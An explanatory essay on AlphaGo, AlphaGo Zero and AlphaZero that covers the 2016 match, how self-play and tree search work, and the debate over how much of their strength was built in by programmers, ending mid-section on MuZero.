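# Is AlphaGo a step towards general intelligence, or a narrow program that runs on its programmers' knowledge?

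## What did AlphaGo do, and what is the disagreement about?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. It was developed by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. DeepMind followed it with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero in 2019, which keep its basic combination of learning and search. DeepMind was founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and perform roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has presented the victory as a step towards AGI ever since. Others saw a program that does only one thing, using knowledge that its programmers put there. The disagreement has lasted ten years, partly because it involves two separate questions.

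### The game and the match

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures and removes an opposing stone, or a connected group of them, by filling the last empty point next to it. Players may not repeat an earlier board position. At the end, each player adds up the empty points they have surrounded and the stones they have captured, and the higher total wins. Hassabis (2016) taught these rules in only two slides in a lecture at Oxford two weeks before the match.

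Each of the 361 intersections on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. Most of these break the capture rule. According to MathWorld, John Tromp worked out the exact number of legal positions in January 2016, and it is on the order of 10^170. That is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can check them all.

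Computers took almost two decades longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess, and the size of the game is only part of the reason. *AlphaGo*, Google's January 2016 post announcing the program, put Go at more than 10^100 times the size of chess, but chess is also far too large to search to the end. At Oxford, Hassabis gave two more specific reasons. First, a typical chess position offers about 20 moves and a typical Go position about 200, so looking six moves ahead means 64 million sequences in chess and 64 trillion in Go. Second, a program that looks only a few moves ahead needs some way to judge who is winning. Adding up the value of the pieces gives a rough answer in chess, but every stone in Go is worth the same. Strong Go players often explain a move by saying that it felt right, which gives programmers very little to write into a program.

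DeepMind trained neural networks to make that judgement. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes example by example until the outputs are close to the desired ones. AlphaGo's networks learned first from games between strong human amateurs, and then by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward depended on whether the program won or lost games against itself. During a match, a search procedure used the networks' estimates to focus on a few promising sequences of moves.

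In October 2015 the program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. Lee was a much harder opponent. DeepMind measured strength in Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Hassabis put the October program at about 3100, Fan at about 2900 and Lee at least 600 points above Fan. On those figures the October version would have won at most about one game in eleven against Lee. Five months later DeepMind had a stronger version. Hassabis told Sam Byford after the first game, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, that the team had been telling people the odds were even.

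The five-game match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, for a prize of one million dollars. AlphaGo beat Lee in every game except the fourth. More than 200 million people watched, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026).

Most of them remember move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge early in the game. In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis told the interviewer Cleo Abram that a Go teacher would slap a pupil's wrist for such a move. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it, and that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, and Hassabis considers the move decisive.

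DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand. Fan Hui, whose account of the move appears on Google Arts & Culture, attributes that number to AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo had learned from human games what humans tend to play. It estimated that almost nobody would choose this move, but its search chose it anyway, which is good evidence that AlphaGo was doing more than copying its examples.

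It is harder to say whether move 37 is evidence of creativity. Lee thought so: "when I saw this move, I changed my mind. Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In the documentary about the match, a DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, basically agrees and describes a system of fairly standard pieces. Lee's and the engineer's remarks are compatible, since a simple procedure, run for a long time, can find a move that no expert had considered. Hassabis himself does not count move 37 as true invention, which he says would require a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

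### Deep Blue, and a charge that came back

IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten a world champion, Garry Kasparov, at chess in 1997, by searching through huge numbers of possible move sequences and scoring the positions it reached. People had largely written the scoring method. Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, traces it to the chess knowledge of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and IBM also gave the machine a guide to opening moves. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, says in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that Deep Blue plays only chess, and that even a small change to the rules would force its makers to build a new system.

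Hassabis, then a student at Cambridge, came away from the match more impressed by Kasparov than by the computer. He told his audience at Oxford that Kasparov could compete with the machine on nearly level terms and could also speak several languages, drive a car and tie his shoelaces. He put the objection most bluntly to Abram in 2026, when he said that Deep Blue's intelligence "was in the minds of the chess grandmasters and the programmers". They had solved the problem, he said, and the program "just dumbly executed the solution". He had made a similar argument by at least 2017, when *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Edward Tsang, reported him as arguing that Deep Blue's intelligence was in its programmers.

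He told Byford that IBM's programmers had distilled the grandmasters' knowledge into rules, whereas DeepMind had given AlphaGo the ability to learn, and it had then learned through practice and study.

Critics later said that AlphaGo's intelligence, like Deep Blue's, belonged to the people behind it. DeepMind's engineers had chosen the networks, the search and the goal, and human players had supplied the first games. Tsang's list of what made a 2017 version so strong starts with a good team of computer scientists and Go experts, and also includes some 30 million board positions from human play. If the critics' reasoning holds for Deep Blue, it is fair to ask why it should not hold for AlphaGo.

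Deep Blue's programmers wrote down how to judge a chess position, whereas AlphaGo's wrote a procedure for learning how to judge a Go position. This distinguishes the two programs better than the fact that nobody at DeepMind could have told AlphaGo to play move 37, because Deep Blue also played better chess than its programmers. How much credit AlphaGo deserves, rather than its programmers, depends on how much they fixed in advance. Whatever programmers settle before learning starts is usually called built-in knowledge. It includes the rules, the format of the input, the structure of the network, the search procedure and the goal.

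### Two questions in one dispute

Hassabis argues that Deep Blue did not learn, because people had given it the answer, and that it could not play even noughts and crosses, a much simpler game, without a complete rewrite. The first criticism largely does not apply to the 2016 version of AlphaGo, but the second applies fully, because that version played only Go.

The first complaint raises the question of source, which is whether the knowledge a system uses came from its designers, from human examples, or from its own learning. AlphaGo was a narrow system, meaning one that is competent at a single task or a small, fixed class of tasks. The second complaint raises the question of continuity, which is whether progress on such tasks gradually adds up to general intelligence.

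Whether AlphaGo relies on its programmers' knowledge is a separate question from whether it is a step towards general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games, and after three days of training it could beat the version that had beaten Lee, but it was still a Go program. Tsang knew of this result and still called the whole achievement a small, though significant, step towards AGI, for reasons unrelated to where the knowledge came from. In Go, the inputs, the available moves and the objective are all clear from the start. A doctor making a diagnosis has to decide which tests to order and weigh accuracy against expense and the patient's comfort, with no final score to show whether the balance was right.

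*Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, a Scientific American guest post from the time of the match, went further. It argued that machines will probably overtake people at any well-defined task, because a machine can drop everything the task does not require. A hoe, for example, digs up roots better than a hand axe but is worse at cutting wood. If that is right, we should expect a specialised program to win at Go, and its win would be poor evidence that programs are becoming more general, even if it had learned the game entirely by itself.

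Relying on human knowledge also doesn't prevent a system from being general. People learn most of what they know from other people, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. Language models such as Google's Gemini learn from enormous amounts of mostly human text, and they handle a far wider range of tasks than AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of its games. Even hand-written parts need not disqualify a system. When an interviewer for CMSWire asked Hassabis whether a model with a lot of hard-coded material could ever count as AGI, he first said no, then said that it depends "what you mean by a lot". He then named AlphaGo as an example of the hybrid systems that interest him.

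Success at one task does little for the next if engineers must supply a lot of new knowledge each time, but if they need to supply very little, the method may carry over even when the trained program does not. AlphaZero's procedure works for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), although a network trained on one of these games cannot play another. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the method with the trained program. When Hassabis spoke of generality in connection with AlphaGo in 2016, he meant that the algorithms were general-purpose, whereas critics who call AlphaGo narrow usually mean the trained program.

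The meaning of "general" has shifted as well. At Oxford in 2016, Hassabis described AGI as the same system, or the same set of algorithms, working across a wide range of tasks without modification. Generality in this sense comes in degrees, and he was willing to call DeepMind's earlier Atari-playing program a general AI within the limits of those games. At Cambridge, in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2025) described the company's original aim as AI with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Under the 2016 description, any widening of the range of tasks is progress towards AGI more or less by definition. The 2025 description sets a threshold, so one would have to argue separately that a series of ever broader game players gets any closer to it.

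Hassabis holds that AlphaGo found its new strategies by learning, and that its search and planning techniques will be a critical part of AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, gives much more of the credit to what the designers built in, and doubts that this kind of learning will reach general intelligence by itself. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that the program learned to play superbly, but considers it a fallacy to assume that progress on narrow programs is continuous with progress towards general intelligence. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, credits the understanding behind such programs to their programmers, and holds that general intelligence differs from what the programs do in kind, not in degree.

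## How does a program learn Go by playing against itself?

Go is hard for computers because they must pick out the few moves worth examining and judge who is ahead. DeepMind used neural networks for both tasks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero's training data came only from games it played against itself, a method called self-play.

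### AlphaGo in 2016

DeepMind trained the 2016 program in stages, starting with a policy network, which takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. The network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS Go server. After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), it predicted the human's move correctly in 57% of new positions. The best earlier result from another research group was 44.4%.

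DeepMind also trained a much simpler move predictor that looks mainly at small local patterns of stones. It was right 24% of the time, but it took only 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. The search later used it for quick playouts.

Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, so the next stage trained a copy of the policy network by playing it against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Choosing opponents at random kept the network from learning only how to beat its latest version. After one day and about 1.3 million games, the refined network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

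DeepMind trained the value network last. This network outputs a single number, the expected result of the game. When trained on human games, it memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the refined policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. This made the two errors nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Self-play was useful here because it could supply far more games than the server had.

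During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations selectively and records how well each move does. It judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a playout, in which the fast predictor chose moves for both sides until the game ended. When the search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most.

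The search worked better with move probabilities from the original network, which imitated human players, than with those from the stronger version refined through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. So in the 2016 program, human games largely determined which moves AlphaGo considered, while self-play had much influence on how it judged the outcome.

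This program beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It also played him in five informal games with less thinking time and lost two. For the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind enlarged the networks and trained the value network on fast games played by the whole program, including its search, instead of by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this step several times, using each improved program to produce the games for the next value network, which is a good part of the idea behind AlphaGo Zero.

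### AlphaGo Zero's search

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human games and the fast playouts, and merged the policy and value networks into one. For any position, this network outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a value, v, from −1 (the player to move will certainly lose) to +1 (the player to move will certainly win). Training starts with random settings, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

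To choose a move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations from the current position, which took about 0.4 seconds. For each move in the tree of positions explored so far, the search stores the probability P that the network gave it, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions that those visits led to. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score:

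Q + U, where U = c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The total covers all moves available in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position and stops. The network evaluates the new position once. Its p supplies the P for each move available there, and its v is included in the average Q of every move along the path, with the sign adjusted for the player who made the move. If the game has ended at that point, the actual result replaces v.

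Q favours moves that have turned out well. U favours moves to which the network gave a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, illustrate the balance between Q and U with two slot machines, one that pays out 60% of the time and one that pays out 40%. The search keeps trying the worse machine, but that machine's share of the tries falls in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of tries, so four times as many tries cut the share in half.

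### A worked example

Suppose that the search has made 100 visits from some position, that c is 1, and that there are only three possible moves.

| Move | P | Visits N | Average value Q | U | Score Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.074 | 0.574 |
| B | 0.1 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.100 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.3 | 11 | 0.35 | 0.250 | 0.600 |

For A, U is 0.6 × 10 / 81, or 0.074. The network gave A by far the highest probability, but after 80 visits its bonus is small. B has the highest score, so the next simulation tries B.

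If the network values the new position reached in this simulation at −0.45 for the player choosing the move, B's average over ten visits drops from 0.55 to 0.45 and its score to about 0.54, now the lowest of the three, so the next simulation would go to C. If the new position looks as good as the earlier ones, B keeps its lead and gets another visit. A move that the network rated low can therefore be explored thoroughly, but only as long as its results stay good.

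If the search stopped at the original 100 visits, AlphaGo Zero would record each move's share of them: 0.80 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.11 for C. These shares, called π, are the training target for the network's move probabilities, which were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Training would therefore raise the probability of A and lower that of C.

It would also push B down slightly, even though B has the best average value, so a search that stops too early can push the network in the wrong direction. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) identifies this as a weakness of the method, because the visit counts can take many more simulations to reflect a good move that the search finds late. If the values in the example stayed fixed, B would overtake A after roughly 450 visits, and after the full 1,600 it would have about 68% of them.

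### From search to training

AlphaGo Zero used this search to choose the moves for both sides. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games would differ. After that, it always took the most visited move. It also added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that it might try unlikely moves. When a game ended, the program scored it and labelled each position with the result z, which was +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost.

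Every position thus came with two targets, the visit shares π and the result z. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

The first term measures how far the predicted result was from the real one. If players win 70% of the games that pass through a given kind of position, the average of this term is smallest when v is 0.4, which is 0.7 minus 0.3. The network therefore learns the average result, although each game gives it only a win or a loss.

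The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. In the example, it is about 0.75 with the old probabilities and would fall to about 0.64 if p matched π exactly. The penalty keeps the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, from growing large. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, the kind of memorising that spoiled the first attempt at a value network.

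The updated network then guides the search in the next batch of games. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only if the new one won more than 55% of 400 games against it. The best network played 25,000 games against itself in each round, and training used positions from the most recent 500,000 games.

### Why imitating the search improves play

Although the network learns from a search that it guided itself, the search adds new information by applying the rules of Go. The network might give a high probability to a move that loses a group of stones, yet value the position correctly once those stones are off the board. The search plays the moves out, finds the worse value a few moves later, and lowers its estimate of the original move, which it then visits less often. Training on the visit counts lowers the move's probability, so the next search starts from a better first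 guess and can spend its simulations on problems further ahead.

After training, AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than without it. Its Elo rating was 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed much the same method and called the search the expert and the network the apprentice. They tested the two halves of the loop separately on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network then won 87 of 162 games against that search while choosing its own moves without searching, so it was faster and no weaker.

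Next, they put the network inside the search to steer it towards promising moves. The combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network made each search take twice as long, but the extra time explains little of that margin, because doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%. The Hex experiments also support using visit shares as the target. A network that learned the full distribution of visits predicted the search's chosen move about as well as one that learned only that move, but it was about 50 Elo points stronger, presumably because it helps to know when two moves were nearly equal.

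None of this guarantees that each round makes the program better. A policy is a rule for choosing moves. Under the standard definition, given by Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, a procedure improves a policy if the new policy does at least as well from every position and better from at least one. Shifting probability towards moves with higher values meets this definition when the values are exact. AlphaGo Zero's values are estimates, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the practical condition that the estimates must be accurate enough.

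The method tolerates imperfect estimates because its result stays close to the network's first guess when there is little evidence and moves away as evidence builds up. Grill and colleagues showed that the visit shares approximate the probabilities that maximize the average value minus a penalty for departing from the network's original probabilities. The penalty weakens as visits accumulate, roughly in proportion to one over their square root. For the example above, the exact solution would give A about 0.64, B 0.23 and C 0.12, so it would have raised B, whereas the visit counts lowered it. A version of the program that used the exact solution reliably outperformed the original, and the advantage was largest when the search was short.

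The number of simulations therefore matters a lot. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that if all moves have the same value, the search visits them roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities, which leaves almost nothing to learn from the visits. With too few simulations, the search rarely moves far from those probabilities, so play hardly improves. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) also notes that AlphaZero, which uses the same kind of search, is not guaranteed to improve with few simulations.

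Early in training the network's values are close to random, so they give the search little guidance. Learning can still start because the result z comes from the rules and not from the network. Game results also mattered for a different learning method that Liu and Wang (2026) used in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, where they trained a Go network called QZero mainly on its own estimates of the position one move later. In three attempts to start this way from scratch, the network collapsed into giving identical outputs. When they first trained it for a while on the final results of games, all three attempts worked.

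QZero also shows that self-play can produce a strong player without any search during training. After five months on seven GPUs, its network reached the rank of 5-dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang put at an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. When they call this comparable to AlphaGo, they mean the 2016 program playing without search, at about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network without search was roughly a thousand points stronger than QZero, though DeepMind used far more hardware, and QZero was still improving when they tested it.

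In smaller games, searching during training may be a poor use of computing power. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, chose Connect Four and seven-by-seven Hex because perfect solvers exist for both, which let them measure exactly how wrong a network's values were. In training, their method looks only one move ahead and uses the best value it finds as the target. It learned more accurate values than their version of AlphaZero, with much less computation. Search still helped to turn those values into good moves. Their nine-by-nine Go results are preliminary and do not show whether AlphaGo Zero could have done without search on the full board.

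### What the training runs produced

DeepMind's first run of AlphaGo Zero lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had taken several months to train. After the three days, DeepMind had the two programs play each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time for each side. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

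That score does not measure how much the human games had held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had also changed the network's design, which made a large difference by itself. A fairer test compared the self-taught player with a second network of the same design, trained on the KGS games. The second network was better at predicting professionals' moves, matching them in 54.3% of positions against 49.0% for the self-taught one. But it lost to the self-taught player, which had overtaken it within the first 24 hours of training. Copying people more closely did not produce better play, which fits what happened at move 37.

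For the second run, DeepMind doubled the depth of the network and trained it for 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then played AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master had the same learning algorithm and network design, but it had started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and fast playouts of the earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 with two hours per side. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858, a gap that corresponds to about 87 wins in 100, close to the match result.

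The absolute ratings deserve more caution than the differences between them. Silver and colleagues note that ratings based only on games between related programs are unrealistically high, and they included the matches against Fan and Lee to calibrate the scale against human players.

Other groups have since reproduced the method. Facebook's ELF OpenGo reached top strength in about two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. Wu's KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. KataGo also started from random play and used no human games, although it needed less computing partly because of features specific to Go.

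### Chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to other games. It counted a draw as 0. It also dropped the 55% test, so the latest network always played the next games.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results. In 100 games of chess at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported a longer match of 1,000 games, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. That gave it about 57% of the points, a much narrower margin than in Go, but draws are common in chess at this level and make any difference in strength look smaller. In shogi,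 it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but 5,000 TPUs were generating games during that time. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many. Once trained, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish, and it still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

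AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It didn't use the symmetry of the board, which is knowledge about Go that DeepMind's programmers had built into AlphaGo Zero.

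## What did the programmers build in, and what did later versions remove?

DeepMind built many things into AlphaGo that it later removed, including board symmetry. The table lists what the programmers supplied to each version before learning began. A plane is a grid of numbers, one for each point on the board.

| Built in | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
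|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 160,000 games, plus 8 million positions from a second Go server | None | None | None |
| Hand-made Go features | Liberties, captures, ladders, eye-filling moves | None | None | None |
| Playout rules | Small stone patterns and a few hand-written features | No playouts | No playouts | No playouts |
| Game rules | In play and throughout the search | In play and throughout the search | In play and throughout the search | In play; the search receives only the legal moves in the current position |
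| Input format | 19 × 19 grid, 48 planes | 19 × 19 grid, 17 planes | Grid matching each board | Grid matching each board; screen images for Atari |
| Rotations and reflections | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a learned model |
| Network design | Separate convolutional networks for policy and value | One residual network | One residual network | Three linked parts, mostly residual |
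| Goal | Win | Win | Best expected result, including draws | Best expected result, or points in Atari |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every point of a grid. A residual network is usually a deeper convolutional network with connections that skip some layers.

### Go knowledge in the first AlphaGo

AlphaGo's programmers gave its networks the results of tactical calculations as well as the positions of the stones. Of the 48 input planes that Silver and colleagues gave the policy network, 12 covered the stones and how recently the players had placed them. Most of the others held tactical results, such as how many stones a move would capture, or how many liberties (empty adjacent points) a group would have afterwards. One plane marked the legal moves that did not fill the player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive.

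Two of AlphaGo's input planes dealt with ladders. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it by one stone, so the stones zigzag across the board until the group reaches safety or the edge. A hand-written search worked out how each ladder would end and gave the network the result. AlphaGo Zero had to learn ladders from its own games. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it mastered them only late in training, since human beginners learn them very early.

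The hand-made planes made AlphaGo stronger. A policy network of the same size that received only the stones and the move history predicted human moves almost as well, getting 54.7% right instead of 55.4%. But when AlphaGo searched with this network, it won only 34% of its games against the version with all 48 planes, a loss of about 115 Elo points from changing only the policy network's inputs.

The fast predictor that chose moves in the playouts also depended on human choices. It used small patterns of stones and a few features that encoded common-sense rules of Go. The programmers chose the kinds of pattern, and training on human games determined how much each pattern counted. The predictor still contained less handcrafted knowledge than the other leading Go programs of the time.

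### What remained in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero as having mastered Go without human knowledge. It also published a list of the knowledge about Go that the program still used:

1. **The rules.** The search uses them to find the legal moves, to work out the position after a series of moves and to score finished games. Games also stop after 722 moves.
2. **Tromp-Taylor scoring.** This version of the scoring rules gives a definite result even if the game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories.
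3. **The shape of the board.** The input is a 19 × 19 grid, and the structure of the network matches it.
4. **Symmetry.** Rotating or reflecting a position does not change who is winning, so every position can serve as eight training examples. The program also always represents the board from the point of view of the player to move.

Silver and colleagues chose these items because someone would have to replace them before the program could learn a different two-player game. They left out tree search because it would also work for chess, and they left out the network design, which DeepMind had taken from image recognition. An automatic procedure tuned the search settings, but it did so by optimising self-play at Go.

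The list contains no advice about good moves. AlphaGo Zero could even fill in its own eyes, a usually terrible move that all earlier Go programs had ruled out.

With AlphaZero, DeepMind had to make those replacements for chess and shogi, which tested the list in practice. Silver and colleagues supplied the rules of each game and used them to design the inputs and outputs. Chess took 119 input planes and shogi 362, compared with 17 for Go, partly because the inputs had to include things like castling rights and captured pieces. They also adjusted the random noise to the typical number of legal moves and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. They otherwise used the same search settings for all three games, but trained a separate network for each.

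Some of this design work mattered little. The programmers had arranged the 4,672 possible outputs for chess by starting square, direction and distance, but a plain list of moves gave almost the same final result after slightly slower training. AlphaZero also beat the champion programs even though its convolutional design fits chess less well than Go. Convolution suits rules that are local and the same everywhere on the board, whereas a queen can cross the whole board and a pawn's options depend on its rank.

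Stockfish, AlphaZero's chess opponent, contained a lot of human knowledge. It scored positions using hand-made features such as the value of the pieces, pawn structure and king safety. Other rules determined which lines it searched more deeply and which it abandoned. It also had an opening book, and tables of perfect play for endgames with up to six or sometimes seven pieces. AlphaZero had none of these. Game-specific programs had long been the strongest in chess and shogi, and *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

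### Marcus's argument about innateness

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. He treats cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a machine, "innate" means present before learning starts. A true blank slate would have no r or k, its a would do little more than adjust the network's weights in response to rewards, and everything else would have to come from experience.

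AlphaGo Zero started with some built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, which Marcus calls a, r and k. His main example is the tree search, which DeepMind's programmers wrote and the program did not learn through self-play. It counts towards both a and r because it is an algorithm that works on a particular data structure. The programmers also built in the rules, the dimensions of the board, and convolutional layers, which let the network recognise a pattern anywhere on the board after learning it in one place. People also decided to use symmetries for Go but not for chess, where they would probably have made the program worse.

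Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with a program DeepMind published in 2015, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen, the score and the available joystick moves. The Atari program had no game rules, no representations designed for a particular game, no extra training examples derived from symmetries and no tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero. Marcus assumes that it could not have reached the top level at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed some of its strength to the structure the Atari program lacked.

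He also suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go and did not report the failure. He has no evidence for this, but his argument doesn't depend on the suspicion. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) accept the underlying assumption in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero. They write that methods that learn without planning ahead are far from the state of the art in chess and Go.

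Marcus considers AlphaGo a hybrid of deep learning and older symbolic techniques, much like the systems he had been recommending. His complaint is only about how DeepMind described it.

DeepMind and Marcus mostly agree on the facts but count different things as built in. DeepMind counted what was specific to Go, which excludes tree search. Marcus counted everything that was there before training, and he considers tree search the most important thing the programmers put in. He is right that *tabula rasa* is a bad description of such a system, but "without human knowledge" is fairly accurate if "knowledge" means knowledge of how to play Go well.

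### How much did each component contribute?

DeepMind measured the effect of network design by training four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and giving each the same search. Two used the older convolutional design and two the residual one. In each pair, one kept the policy and value networks separate and the other combined them. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 games in 100, so these human design choices made the program much stronger.

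The residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers in their main part against 12 in the older design, so the skip connections may not account for all of the first 600 points. Every network learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already played, so the test doesn't show how strong the older design would have become by generating its own games. The test also doesn't separate the effect of design from the effect of learning, because all four networks were trained, and even the best design plays at random before training.

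The effect of search looks larger still, since it raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055 to 5,185. Credit for the rating cannot be neatly divided between learning and the programmers who wrote the search, because the network had learned from searches that it guided itself.

Silver and colleagues had tested the 2016 program with different parts missing, which shows how much the parts depend on each other:

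| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts, neither network | 1,457 |
| Search with playouts and the policy network | 2,416 |
| Search with playouts and both networks | 2,890 |

The policy network and the search each played like a good amateur, but together they were about 900 rating points stronger than either alone. Other Go programs had used tree search for years, and the best of them in this tournament, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929. So AlphaGo needed its search, but search by itself was not enough to reach the professional level. Because the result required both, we can't work out how much each contributed by subtracting one rating from another.

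The best available test of whether AlphaGo needed human Go knowledge is AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master. Master still used human games, hand-made inputs and playouts, and Zero used none of them. The win shows that a program could do without all three and still become stronger than Master. Since all three differed at once, we cannot tell which of them held Master back, if any did.

DeepMind did not test AlphaGo Zero without convolution, or without search during training. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something with a similar function, learned as well in a comparable time. All four programs use convolution, so comparing them can't test his prediction. QZero learned a good deal of Go without a built-in search tree, but nobody has shown that a network can learn as much that way.

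### Does general machinery count as the programmers' knowledge?

The main reply to Marcus is that most of what DeepMind built in is general. The tree search has no built-in knowledge of which Go moves are good, and the network design came from programs that classify photographs. The rules are specific to Go, but they define the problem, and human players get them too. So it is hard to say of AlphaGo Zero what Hassabis said of Deep Blue, that its intelligence was in the minds of its programmers.

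Marcus reasonably answers that machinery can be general within a class of problems and useless outside it. He describes DeepMind's approach as a reductive strategy, in which researchers get a system to work and then remove as much of what is built in as possible. If this succeeds for Go, chess and shogi, we learn what is sufficient for two-player games without hidden information or chance. Other tasks may need different machinery, and Marcus suggests syntactic trees for language, geometry for understanding scenes, and a grasp of other people's minds for problems that involve forming coalitions.

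The Atari program and AlphaZero had quite different machinery, and he also thought that a system able to handle both kinds of game would probably need a broader set of mechanisms than either had used alone.

### MuZero

DeepMind built such a system less than two years later. AlphaZero's search had relied on a simulator, which applied the rules to work out the position after each move. MuZero replaced the simulator with a learned model in three parts:

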